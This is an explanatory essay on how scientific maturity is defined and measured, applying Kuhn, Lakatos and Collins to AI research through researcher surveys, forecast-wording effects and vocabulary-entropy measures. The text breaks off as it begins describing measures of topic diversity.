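# Scientific maturity in AI research: how agreement and fragmentation are measured, and what they imply for forecasts

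## What makes a science mature

Scientific maturity is the degree to which a field shares principles, methods and standards of success, so that new work builds on settled work. Physics and chemistry are the standard examples of mature fields. *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016) notes that physicists and sociologists alike rank these two as the "hardest" disciplines, and sociology and political science as the "softest". The modern idea of maturity owes most to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, whose book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962, second edition 1970) tied it to agreement on fundamentals.

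Artificial intelligence is hard to place on this scale. Its systems improve quickly, yet leading researchers disagree about how those systems work and what they still lack. They disagree even within deep learning, today's dominant technique, which trains many-layered neural networks on data by gradually adjusting their connection strengths. Kiasari (2025), in *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?*, describes a split among deep-learning researchers between "scaling" and "inductive bias". Scaling means improving a model mainly by increasing its size, training data and computation. An inductive bias is an assumption about the problem that designers build into a model before training. Kiasari gives the dispute a single sentence and does not report how many researchers are in each camp.

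According to the best-known account of scientific maturity, a field as divided as AI research should progress slowly. AI has progressed quickly, so either the account fits AI poorly or researchers agree on more than they seem to.

### From rival schools to normal science

In Kuhn's account, a science matures in stages, starting with competing schools. Before Newton, some writers on optics thought light was particles given off by bodies, others thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and still others thought it involved something the eye sends out. Each school stressed the observations its own theory explained best, and either adjusted the theory to fit the rest or left them for later. Because they had no common body of belief to take for granted, each writer rebuilt the subject from its foundations and wrote as much against the other schools as about nature. Kuhn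 insisted that these writers were scientists, but he thought their combined work was something less than science.

Competition between schools ends when one school does something the others cannot ignore. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. One group treated attraction as basic and repulsion as a side effect, another treated both as equally basic, and a third thought electricity was a fluid that runs through conductors. If electricity is a fluid, it should be possible to bottle it. Several people tried, and the result was the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to win electricians over to his theory, even though the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

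Franklin's work became what Kuhn called a paradigm. Kuhn used the word for the achievements, theories, methods and standards that a research community takes for granted. The central achievement must be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them problems to work on. A paradigm does not have to explain everything, and no paradigm has ever done so.

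After that comes normal science, cumulative problem-solving inside an accepted paradigm. According to Kuhn, it goes faster because researchers stop restating and defending first principles in every publication, and because they gain the confidence to do precise and expensive work that would be too risky if the foundations might be wrong. He thought researchers studying electricity reached this point somewhere between 1740 and 1780. He called the acquisition of a paradigm "a sign of maturity in the development of any given scientific field".

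A science that is mature in this sense can still go through upheaval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* entry, scientists in a normal period do not set out to test their guiding theory. They treat conflicting results as anomalies, and explain them away or ignore them where they can. But especially awkward anomalies, such as one that casts doubt on an instrument much of the field relies on, can accumulate and lead to a general loss of confidence, called a crisis. If the community then adopts a new paradigm, that is a revolution, and normal science resumes under the new paradigm. Some explanations that the old paradigm supplied may be lost.

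In a postscript to the 1970 edition, Kuhn took back part of his claim about maturity. He now thought that even the rival schools of an immature field have paradigms, so acquiring a first paradigm cannot mark the transition to maturity. A mature field has a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever enough practitioner will succeed. This test is much easier to apply than the original because an observer can ask whether people in a field know what to work on next and have good reason to expect results, without first deciding whether they all believe the same theory.

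Historians have also questioned how distinct the stages are. In *Constructive Controversy and the Growth of Knowledge*, Rudwick argues that normal science was often more innovative than Kuhn allowed and revolutions often less disruptive. Controversy within a small group of active researchers, who collaborated as well as argued, has often produced the work that later research took as its model. If so, open dispute is weak evidence that a field is stuck.

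### Rival programmes and the speed of discovery

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought a line of research should be judged by how it performs against the facts over time, not by how many people agree with it. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) pointed out that whole populations have believed absurdities, and that a theory can have great scientific value even if nobody believes it.

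Lakatos's unit of assessment is the research programme. Each programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up. In Newtonian physics, the core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict what an astronomer will see tonight, a Newtonian needs these laws and further assumptions, such as the positions, masses and speeds of the planets and how the atmosphere bends light. The further assumptions form a protective belt around the core. If a planet strays from its predicted path, logic shows only that at least one of the laws or other assumptions is false. The Newtonian keeps the laws and adjusts the belt, perhaps by proposing an unseen planet whose gravity would explain the deviation and then working out where it must be.

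This could let scientists avoid ever admitting error, so Lakatos used novel prediction to tell honest persistence from evasion. Edmond Halley, working within Newton's programme, used a short stretch of a comet's path to calculate when it would return, and seventy-two years later it did. A programme is progressive if it keeps producing such predictions and some of them succeed. It is degenerating if its members only adjust the belt to fit facts already known, as Lakatos accused Marxists of doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* entry stresses that this makes scientific standing a matter of degree, and that a degenerating programme can recover.

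Kuhn held that no rule compels the choice between paradigms during a scientific revolution. Lakatos replied that researchers tend to leave degenerating programmes for progressive ones, and have good reason to. He also asked for patience with young programmes, which may need decades before they predict anything. Several programmes can therefore coexist for a long time in a healthy field, so the number of rival schools would be a poor measure of a field's health.

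The American sociologist Randall Collins described the natural sciences as "high-consensus, rapid-discovery" fields. He used "rapid discovery" for fields that move quickly to new findings because old ones are no longer in dispute. As Evans and colleagues summarize his account, the process began when new equipment let scientists produce phenomena that nobody had seen before. Reputations came to depend on finding the next one, and reopening an old question earned little credit, which is largely why researchers stopped arguing about past results.

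Kuhn and Collins both expect consensus and fast discovery to occur together, but they disagree about the cause. Kuhn thinks consensus comes first and makes fast discovery possible. Collins thinks each encourages the other, because agreement frees people to pursue new results and the supply of new results gives them a reason to agree. Evans and colleagues, who later measured both properties in the wording of published abstracts, use them as signs of a paradigm and consider this compatible with either explanation.

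Kuhn's and Collins's accounts imply different readings of fast progress in AI. If Kuhn is right, fast progress is a reason to suspect that researchers have already settled the fundamentals, at least within the school making the progress. He thought individual schools could advance even in an immature field, but that their progress is hard to see from outside because each school keeps questioning the foundations of the others. If Collins is right, better equipment can lead to discoveries while deep questions are still open, and researchers may then stop arguing about those questions more out of impatience than conviction. Such a field could look settled and still be unable to explain its own results.

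### Four things a field can agree on

Much of the confusion about maturity comes from using "consensus" for four kinds of agreement. A field can agree on its goals, on general principles about how its subject works, on its day-to-day methods and tools, and on standards of evaluation, which define what counts as success. In a settled science all four tend to go together, so it is easy to forget that they are separate.

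In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists all worked with the quantitative rules of John Dalton's atomic theory, even though they disagreed, "sometimes vehemently" in Kuhn's words, about its central claim that atoms exist. One rule was that a compound always contains its elements in the same proportion by weight. Water, for example, has about eight parts of oxygen to one of hydrogen. Another was that when two elements form more than one compound, the weights of one element that combine with a fixed weight of the other are in simple ratios. Carbon dioxide, for example, has twice as much oxygen per gram of carbon as carbon monoxide.

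Critics cited disputes over the nature of matter as a counterexample to Kuhn's picture of unanimous scientists. Kuhn rejected this, arguing that how much a community must agree on depends on what it does, and that chemists could analyse and combine substances without a shared view of atoms. But these chemists did share some principles as well as methods, because a rule of constant proportion is itself a general statement about nature. They lacked an agreed account of why the rules held. A claim of "agreement on principles" therefore needs to specify whether scientists agree on the regularities or on what explains them.

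Measuring agreement on standards of evaluation takes similar care, since people may endorse the same standard but apply it differently. Physicists in the early twentieth century all wanted their theories to be consistent, but Einstein found the inconsistency in the old quantum theory intolerable, while Niels Bohr and others expected ordinary work to resolve it in time. They would have given the same answer to a survey question about whether consistency matters.

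### The approaches to AI, and whether Kuhn's scheme fits them

AI research has several long-standing approaches, and people in the field often call them paradigms.

- Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules written by people, and reaches conclusions by applying the rules.
- Probabilistic AI represents uncertain knowledge as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in.
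- Neural AI trains networks of simple connected units by adjusting the strength of the connections; deep learning is its many-layered form.
- Evolutionary AI generates many candidate solutions, keeps the better ones, and varies and recombines them over many rounds.
- Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with rewards for actions that turn out well.

These are not rivals in the way that theories of light were. A neural network can learn from rewards, and one program can use both written rules and probabilities. The list mixes views about what knowledge consists of with techniques for acquiring it, and only the views have to conflict.

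Kuhn's single-paradigm rule may not suit AI, because he was writing about natural science and AI may be closer to engineering. Computing has many approaches that persist together. Kiasari's example is procedural, functional and object-oriented programming, three styles of organising a program that coexist and sometimes complement each other. A strict reading of Kuhn would class computing as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that competing schools still dispute the fundamentals, and so as immature. Kiasari also argues that scientists disagree in every discipline and that Kuhn accounts for this with circular reasoning. Kuhn conceded that sciences contain schools with incompatible viewpoints, but called them rare and their competition usually short, without giving a measure of either. If every field with lasting rival approaches is classed as not yet mature, the claim that mature sciences have one paradigm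 is true by definition.

Kuhn's own text partly supports the objection. He set technology, medicine and law apart as fields that exist mainly to meet an outside need. He wrote that scientists can choose problems they have good reason to think they can solve, while engineers must often take on whatever urgently needs solving. Much AI research happens in companies with products to sell, which is closer to the engineer's situation.

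One reply is that the social pattern may carry over even if AI is not a science. Partridge (1990), in *Does AI have a methodology different from software engineering?*, raised the same doubt and assumed for simplicity that similar descriptions of progress might apply to engineering. He found plenty of normality in the AI of his day, pointing to the commercial software companies that routinely produced simple expert systems (programs that apply a human specialist's rules). Because he assumed the parallel and only illustrated it, his paper does little to answer Kiasari's charge of circularity.

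Kuhn gave a better answer in his 1970 postscript. He admitted that his own account was circular, since he had defined paradigms by communities and communities by paradigms. He proposed identifying a community first, from the conferences people attend, the drafts they exchange and the work they cite, and only then finding out what its members share. Such communities may have a hundred members or fewer. With the community already identified, an investigator can check whether its members agree, and may find that they don't. The order matters because anyone free to redraw the boundaries afterwards could divide a field full of disagreement into groups small enough for each to look mature.

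So the objection shows that not every field has to go through Kuhn's stages in order. It applies much less to the narrower question of which goals, principles, methods and standards a given group shares, and an engineer can answer that as well as a physicist can.

People have used the maturity of AI research to argue both for and against expecting sudden advances, which are single steps that bring as much progress as many years at the previous rate. Whether the field is mature is a separate question from whether any measure of maturity helps forecast such advances.

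## What AI researchers say they agree on

The most direct way to find out whether researchers in a field agree is to ask them, a method that goes back to Lodahl and Gordon's *The Structure of Scientific Fields and the Functioning of University Graduate Departments* (1972). According to Pfeffer (1993), they surveyed professors and department chairs in 20 departments of physics, chemistry, sociology and political science. Respondents ranked those four fields, plus biology, economics and psychology, on the "amount of consensus over paradigms (law, theory, and methodology)", and gave similar rankings. Social scientists also reported less agreement than physical scientists about what courses should cover and what a graduate degree should require.

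The answers about courses are probably better evidence than the ranking. A physicist who ranks sociology low may only be repeating its reputation, whereas professors have to decide what their own students must learn and know how hard it was to decide. The ranking question also combined laws, theories and methods, so a field whose members share methods but no theory could be ranked almost anywhere. AI may well be such a field.

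### Turning answers into an indicator

A survey measures agreement among the people who answer it, and there is no register of AI researchers to draw them from. AI Impacts, which has run surveys since 2016, invites people who have published at leading conferences. For its latest round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers in mid-2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% includes unfinished surveys, and about 5% of the people invited finished one.

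A large sample does not make up for a low response rate. If one person in ten replies and half of those hold some view, the share of all invited researchers who hold it could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The true share is unlikely to be near either end, since busy people ignore surveys whatever they think about AI, but the replies alone are not enough to determine it.

The subject of the question also matters. A question about how much symbolic AI a reasoning system needs concerns principles, and one about whether researchers test their systems rigorously concerns standards of evaluation. The most popular question, when machines will match people, does not directly concern goals, principles, methods or standards.

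Researchers' answers are usually summarised by the median, which does not measure how much they agree. Suppose there are two panels of seven researchers, and each researcher names the year in which they expect some milestone.

| | Answers | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 2036, 2038, 2039, 2040, 2041, 2042, 2045 | 2040 | 2038 to 2042 |
| Panel B | 2028, 2030, 2035, 2040, 2055, 2070, 2100 | 2040 | 2030 to 2070 |

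The median is the fourth answer in each row. The lower quartile is the middle of the three answers below it, and the upper quartile is the middle of the three above. The distance between the quartiles, called the interquartile range, is 4 years for panel A and 40 for panel B. Both panels have the same median, so a headline that gave only the median would leave out this difference.

A wide range can also come from people who agree completely. If every member of a third panel gives a 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2070, their combined forecast has the same quartiles as panel B's answers. The range reflects uncertainty that they all share. To measure disagreement, an analyst has to compare individual forecasts. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this by shading the band that contains the central half of individual forecasts. Earlier charts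 of the same surveys showed a random selection of individual answers, so readers had to guess how typical they were.

### What researchers think of current methods

In 2018 the writer Martin Ford published *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with almost two dozen prominent AI researchers. They disagreed about where the field stood, how to advance it and when it would produce humanlike intelligence. The technologist Ray Kurzweil expected humanlike intelligence by 2029, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it might come by 2200. Ford said in Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence*, "This is an unsettled field. It's not like physics."

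The interviewees agreed more about what to do next. Many pointed to unsupervised learning, in which a system learns without examples that people have labelled. Few thought deep learning would reach humanlike intelligence on its own, yet its enthusiasts ridiculed the alternatives. Kuhn's later test of maturity is whether researchers know what to work on and have reason to expect results, and by that test the field was more mature than Ford's verdict suggests. The shared hunch was fairly good, since today's language models learn largely from unlabelled text, though some interviewees had in mind systems that explore the world like a child, and these models do not. The book probably exaggerates the disagreement, because a writer who picks two dozen famous researchers will tend to collect people known for distinctive views.

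The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, surveyed its community for a presidential panel's report, AAAI (2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Commentators most often quote the result on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that matches people across most intellectual work. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

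The question was about scaling up "current AI approaches", which covers everything researchers now do, but people often retell the result as a verdict on language models. For example, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites the figure as evidence that many researchers doubt the approach of predicting the next word in a sentence. Because the question asked only about scaling up, someone who expects language models to lead to AGI after a few new training ideas could have answered "unlikely".

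Brookings also reports the figure as 76% of the 475 researchers, but the base may be smaller because respondents chose which of the survey's themes to answer. Slightly over 55%, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the report's chapter on hype, drew 36% and warns readers to keep this self-selection in mind. People presumably chose the themes they cared about, which tends to make a field look more united on each theme than it is.

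Even at face value, the 76% is agreement about what will not work. Researchers can share a doubt and have incompatible views of the remedy, and responses to another question in the same survey suggest that they do. AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would need, which is about as close as the survey comes to a question of principle. About 38% of those who answered said a quarter or less, 37% said roughly half, and 25% said three quarters or more.

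The researchers agreed more on other matters. 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 77% rated combining learning with reasoning as very important. Of those who answered on evaluation, 75% agreed that a "lack of rigor in evaluating AI systems is impeding AI research progress", and 8% disagreed. This last result makes it harder to treat agreement as a sign of maturity, because the researchers agreed that their field's standards are poor.

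Opinion about current methods may have shifted since then. In early October 2026, Cybernews conducted a small poll of 103 researchers who had written or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental discovery, 26.2% that current methods might be enough and 19.4% that they are enough. These figures are not directly comparable with the 76%, because "current methods" may include improvements that "scaling up" leaves out. Even a random sample of 103 people would also have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. At most, the poll is a reason not to assume that a large majority still considers current methods insufficient.

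### Forecast dates and the effect of wording

AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will do everything people do, and it words the question in two ways. In the task question, it asks about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as "AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the occupation question, it asks about "full automation of labor", the point at which "machines could be built" to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the years by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each. The answers to the task question and the 2024 occupation figure come from Portfolio, and the two earlier occupation figures come from the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

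| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too. The second date should therefore be no later than the first. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and phrasing contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That doesn't fit the definition, which requires only that such machines could be built. Respondents may still have read it that way, or the word "occupation" may have made them think of particular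 jobs that seem hard to automate.

Rewording the question moved the 2024 answer by 56 years. The task-based answer was 2061 in the first survey, in 2016, and real changes of opinion had moved it by 19 years by 2024. A large difference between two groups of researchers may therefore reflect only the question each group saw. The gap between the answers to the two questions has narrowed in each round, which could mean that respondents are starting to think about them in the same way. AI Impacts found that the earlier, task-based dates have received far more publicity, and it now recommends a single estimate that combines both. A combined estimate makes selective quotation harder, but it hides the inconsistency, which is one of the more informative results in the series.

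The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, surveys the same panel of experts repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counts computer scientists, economists and technologists as experts, so consensus on the panel is not consensus among AI researchers. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI in that round, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

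The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records on past predictions, also gave 80% and named 2047. Because the dates assume that the agreement happens, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and about 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls between those years. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians from two separate answers. The range from 2039 to 2065 also appears to describe the typical expert's uncertainty, like the third panel above, so it is not a good measure of how far experts disagree.

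The question also asked when panellists will agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it does. The institute had trouble with similar wording in an earlier round, when it asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. The forum post *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute's report first presented this as the probability that the scenario would happen, and that the institute corrected it after criticism. The expected share can differ from that probability. Someone who thinks the scenario is impossible, but expects a quarter of the panel to choose it out of enthusiasm, should answer 25%.

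### Disagreement about what "intelligence" means

Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% of its respondents said that AGI already exists. Someone could agree with them and still consistently answer 2050 to the Forecasting Research Institute's question, so part of the apparent disagreement about AGI comes from different definitions.

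Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the problem to the concept of intelligence itself. He cites a collection of some 70 definitions of intelligence from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. A scientific concept defines what researchers have to explain, what counts as evidence and how to measure progress. Early AI researchers had no shared concept of intelligence, so they studied particular abilities such as problem-solving or language, and each group judged its own progress. Whenever a system succeeded at something, people then changed what they counted as intelligence. Nguyen argues that if every group measures a different thing, evaluation may fragment and results may no longer build on one another.

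Nguyen illustrates the confusion with conflicting verdicts on language models. Researchers who tested GPT-4, released in 2023, thought it could reasonably be considered an early and incomplete AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that such models are intelligent and understand language. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has said that current systems are not as smart as a household cat. Nguyen argues that the first judgement is based on performance, Hinton's on behaviour and LeCun's on reasoning. If each had its own word, much of the disagreement would disappear. But "reasoning" also needs to be split into separate terms, because researchers disagree about what it requires. In the AAAI survey, only 57% of respondents said that a process must involve multiple steps to count as reasoning, and 37% said that it must guarantee correctness.

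Disagreement about what intelligence means may not slow AI research. A physicist cannot do much without an agreed meaning of mass, but Nguyen concedes that "intelligence" does not play that role in AI, and he doubts that a universal definition is attainable. He instead lists features that vary by degree, including learning, planning, abstraction and efficiency. An engineer who wants a translation program to make fewer errors needs a definition of an error, but not of intelligence. Nineteenth-century chemists likewise made progress while they argued about whether atoms exist.

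The lack of an agreed definition of intelligence probably weakens claims about the whole field. Researchers can build on each other's work on translation or protein structure without settling what intelligence is, but they need some view of AI's goal to judge how far it has come or still has to go. Most of the well-known surveys collect such judgments. The AAAI respondents who complained of poor evaluation most often blamed a lack of suitable methods, which is consistent with Nguyen's argument but doesn't show that a better definition would lead to those methods.

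### Problems with surveys as a measure of maturity

Researchers can agree on principles but disagree about dates, or agree on a date for different reasons. Two researchers may both believe that scaling is enough, while one expects AGI in 2030 and the other expects shortages of chips and electricity to delay it until 2045. Two others may both say 2040, one because she trusts scaling and the other because he expects a revival of symbolic AI. Median forecasts can also stay similar while the field changes. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), a poll first published in short form in 2014, reported that the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. A decade later, AI Impacts reported a median of 2042. The samples and questions differ, so the match is partly luck, but the similar dates don't reflect how enormously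 the field's methods changed over that decade.

Still, the wide scatter in forecast dates suggests that AI's foundational principles, general statements from which researchers could predict what new systems will do, are missing or not widely shared. Astronomers agree on the date of the next eclipse because they have laws that let them calculate it from known facts. If AI had similar principles, forecasts would scatter less, at least among people who agreed about funding and chips. The scatter doesn't show whether researchers differ because they belong to rival schools or because none of them knows enough to predict the dates.

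O'Donovan and colleagues object to forecasting questions altogether. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides their diversity. They instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and no category accounted for more than 11% of the answers. This wording has its own bias, because people who share the same worries can still give different answers when each may name only one.

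According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the survey draws its sample. If people inside those companies have seen results that others have not, the survey measures agreement among researchers who are less informed.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) partly tests this through interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The interviewees mostly expected AI systems to get better at coding, then mathematics and eventually AI research itself. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people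 at the companies. One explanation is that people at the companies have inside knowledge. Another is that people who expect rapid progress go to work there, or have reason to promote the idea once they do. Fortune (2025) notes that such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was also an insider, but he said that scaling up language models would not reach human-level AI. Twenty-five interviews are too few to choose between these explanations. If the companies and the universities now form separate communities, Kuhn's advice to identify a community before asking what it shares would mean surveying them separately.

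Opinions also lag behind results. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a benchmark, run by the evaluation group METR, that measures how long a software task, in human working time, an AI model can complete with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Eighteen days later, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Publishing survey results adds further delay. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

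Lag matters less when a survey is used to measure consensus, because the aim is to learn what researchers believe, even if their beliefs are out of date. It becomes a serious problem when someone cites the 76% from early 2025 as evidence about the systems of late 2026. Surveying the same people again helps with both uses. In the summer of 2025 and again the following spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Among experts who answered both times, the share whose most likely level was "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. This directly measures convergence among experts, which a single survey cannot do, but they converged on the size of AI's effects and may still disagree about how AI works.

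## Measuring agreement and diversity in research papers

Statistics on research papers do not depend on who answers a survey or how its questions are worded. Their weakness is that analysts have to infer what researchers agree on from the topics they work on and the words they choose.

Early attempts to measure agreement went badly. In 1970 Derek de Solla Price reasoned that researchers in a fast-moving field would mostly cite recent work. His "Immediacy Index" measured how quickly citations went out of date, and it seemed to rank the sciences in the expected order. Evans and colleagues recount that later work showed the index mainly reflected how fast each literature was growing. If the number of papers doubles every five years, half of all papers are less than five years old, so about half of an author's references would be recent even if they were picked at random. If the number doubles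 every twenty years, the figure is 16%. The AI literature has grown so fast that it would score highly on Price's index however much or little its authors agreed.

Biancani reports in *A Hard Science is Good to Find* that a 1983 review of seven approaches to measuring scientific maturity found none that reliably separated the hard sciences from the soft ones. Two later measures did better. One is the length of dissertations, which are shorter in fields where authors don't need to restate the fundamentals. The other is the share of a journal's page area that graphs take up. Neither measures the speed of discovery, and online publishing has made page area hard to define.

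### Agreement in vocabulary

Evans and colleagues measured agreement by the words used in papers. They expected researchers who share core theories and methods to repeat the same terms, and rival schools to spread their writing across many terms.

Their measure of consensus uses entropy, which is high when a text spreads its use evenly over many words. To calculate it, take each word's share of the text, *p*, multiply it by the logarithm of *p*, add up the results and reverse the sign. If a text has *V* different words, its entropy cannot exceed log *V*, which it reaches when all the words are equally common. Consensus is then:

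consensus = 1 − (entropy ÷ log *V*)

Suppose a field uses only four words. If each makes up a quarter of the text, entropy is at its maximum and consensus is 0. If one word makes up 70% and the others 10% each, entropy is about 0.94 (using natural logarithms). The maximum is about 1.39, so consensus is 1 − 0.94/1.39, or about 0.32.

Evans and colleagues measured how vocabulary changes by dividing the years 1991 to 2011 into seven three-year windows and comparing each with the one before. They used cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. To measure stability, they compared word counts, so common words affect the score most. To measure rapid discovery, they recorded only whether each word appears and subtracted the similarity from 1, so a high score means that many words appeared or disappeared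 between windows.

| Word | Uses in earlier window | Uses in later window |
|---|---|---|
| energy | 70 | 70 |
| field | 10 | 10 |
| quark | 10 | 0 |
| lattice | 10 | 0 |
| boson | 0 | 10 |
| neutrino | 0 | 10 |

In this invented example, stability is (70 × 70 + 10 × 10) ÷ (70² + 10² + 10² + 10²) = 5,000 ÷ 5,200 ≈ 0.96. Each window has four words, two of which appear in both, so rapid discovery is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. The field scores well on both measures because it kept its main term and replaced half its vocabulary. Evans and colleagues expected this combination in a mature science, where a settled core lets researchers pick up new topics and drop them quickly.

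Evans and colleagues applied the three measures to the titles and abstracts of 167,959 journal articles, a 5% random sample from eight disciplines. The natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on all three. The consensus scores followed the usual order from hard to soft sciences. So did the stability scores, except that economics ranked above biology and almost level with mathematics, which Evans and colleagues suggest is because economists increasingly use mathematical models. The rapid discovery scores followed the order less closely. Chemistry ranked first, biology also ranked above physics, and sociology and political science showed more turnover than economics and psychology.

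They also suggested that the measures could help detect paradigm shifts, a use that would suit AI. A shift may have occurred if a field's vocabulary is concentrated in two successive periods but on different words, so that consensus stays high while stability is low.

### The effect of corpus size

The physics sample contains twenty times as much text as the sociology sample. Evans and colleagues give word counts for each window, and the totals closely follow the results.

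| Discipline | Words in sample | Rank by words | Rank by stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 5.14 million | 1 | 1 |
| Chemistry | 4.05 million | 2 | 2 |
| Biology | 1.06 million | 3 | 5 |
| Mathematics | 0.73 million | 4 | 3 |
| Economics | 0.68 million | 5 | 4 |
| Psychology | 0.51 million | 6 | 6 |
| Sociology | 0.26 million | 7 | 7 |
| Political science | 0.24 million | 8 | 8 |

This could be a coincidence, since the harder sciences also publish more. But there is a reason to expect consensus to rise with the amount of text. Imagine a field in which every second word is "model" and all the other words are different. Ten words of its text give a consensus of 0.16, a hundred give 0.33 and a thousand give 0.39, although the pattern of word use stays the same. This happens because words that occur only once raise log *V* faster than they raise entropy. In real text, new words become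 rarer as the text gets longer, so the effect is weaker, but it should still raise consensus.

Small samples can distort the other two measures as well. A rare word that sociologists use in every period may be missing from one window by chance, which lowers stability and looks like rapid discovery. This may partly explain why sociology and political science, which had the least text, showed more turnover than economics and psychology. The sociology records were also short, averaging 22 words per article in 1991–1993 against 76 in physics, which suggests that many had a title but no abstract.

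Sample size can't fully explain the scores, because biology has more text than mathematics or economics and scored lower than both on stability. Still, the gap between physics and sociology is probably smaller than it looks. Evans and colleagues got similar results with broader samples of each discipline and with sequences of up to five words, but neither check makes the samples equal in size. Biancani had already warned about this problem after comparing papers from seven departments at Stanford University. Medicine ranked first for similarity between papers, ahead of physics, and she suspected that this was partly because it had by far the most papers, and so more chances of a close match. The remedy is to randomly cut every sample to the same number of words, repeat this many times and average the scores.

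It is also hard to tell whether the measure works. Kindel (2019), in *Measuring paradigmaticness*, questioned using academics' rankings as the ground truth, since it is unclear what those rankings measure. If they mostly reflect reputation, a measure that reproduces them has only been shown to detect reputation. Kindel also pointed out that titles and abstracts show how scientists present their work, which may differ from its substance, and asked whether paradigms exist in whole disciplines or in smaller groups within them.

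Computer science was not among the eight disciplines, so this work does not score AI. Evans and colleagues note that their formulas would work on conference proceedings, where much AI research appears. Doing so would require correcting for size, because AI's output has grown so much that growth alone could raise consensus.

Even after correction, a high score would show only that researchers write about the same things, perhaps because they share goals or methods. They could still disagree completely about principles. For example, a paper arguing that language models can reason has almost the same vocabulary as one arguing that they cannot.

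### Diversity of topics

The same arithmetic can make a field look unhealthy. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied the AI papers among 1.84 million articles posted to the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020. They worried that the field might commit too early to deep learning and become a monoculture, where one approach has displaced most others, whether or not anyone understands its principles.

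They used a topic model, an algorithm that groups words by how they occur together in abstracts. It produced 750 topics, and they removed 193 that were too generic or too hard to interpret. Each paper is a mixture of the remaining topics, so they could calculate each topic's share of the field in a given year. They then measured diversity in three ways.

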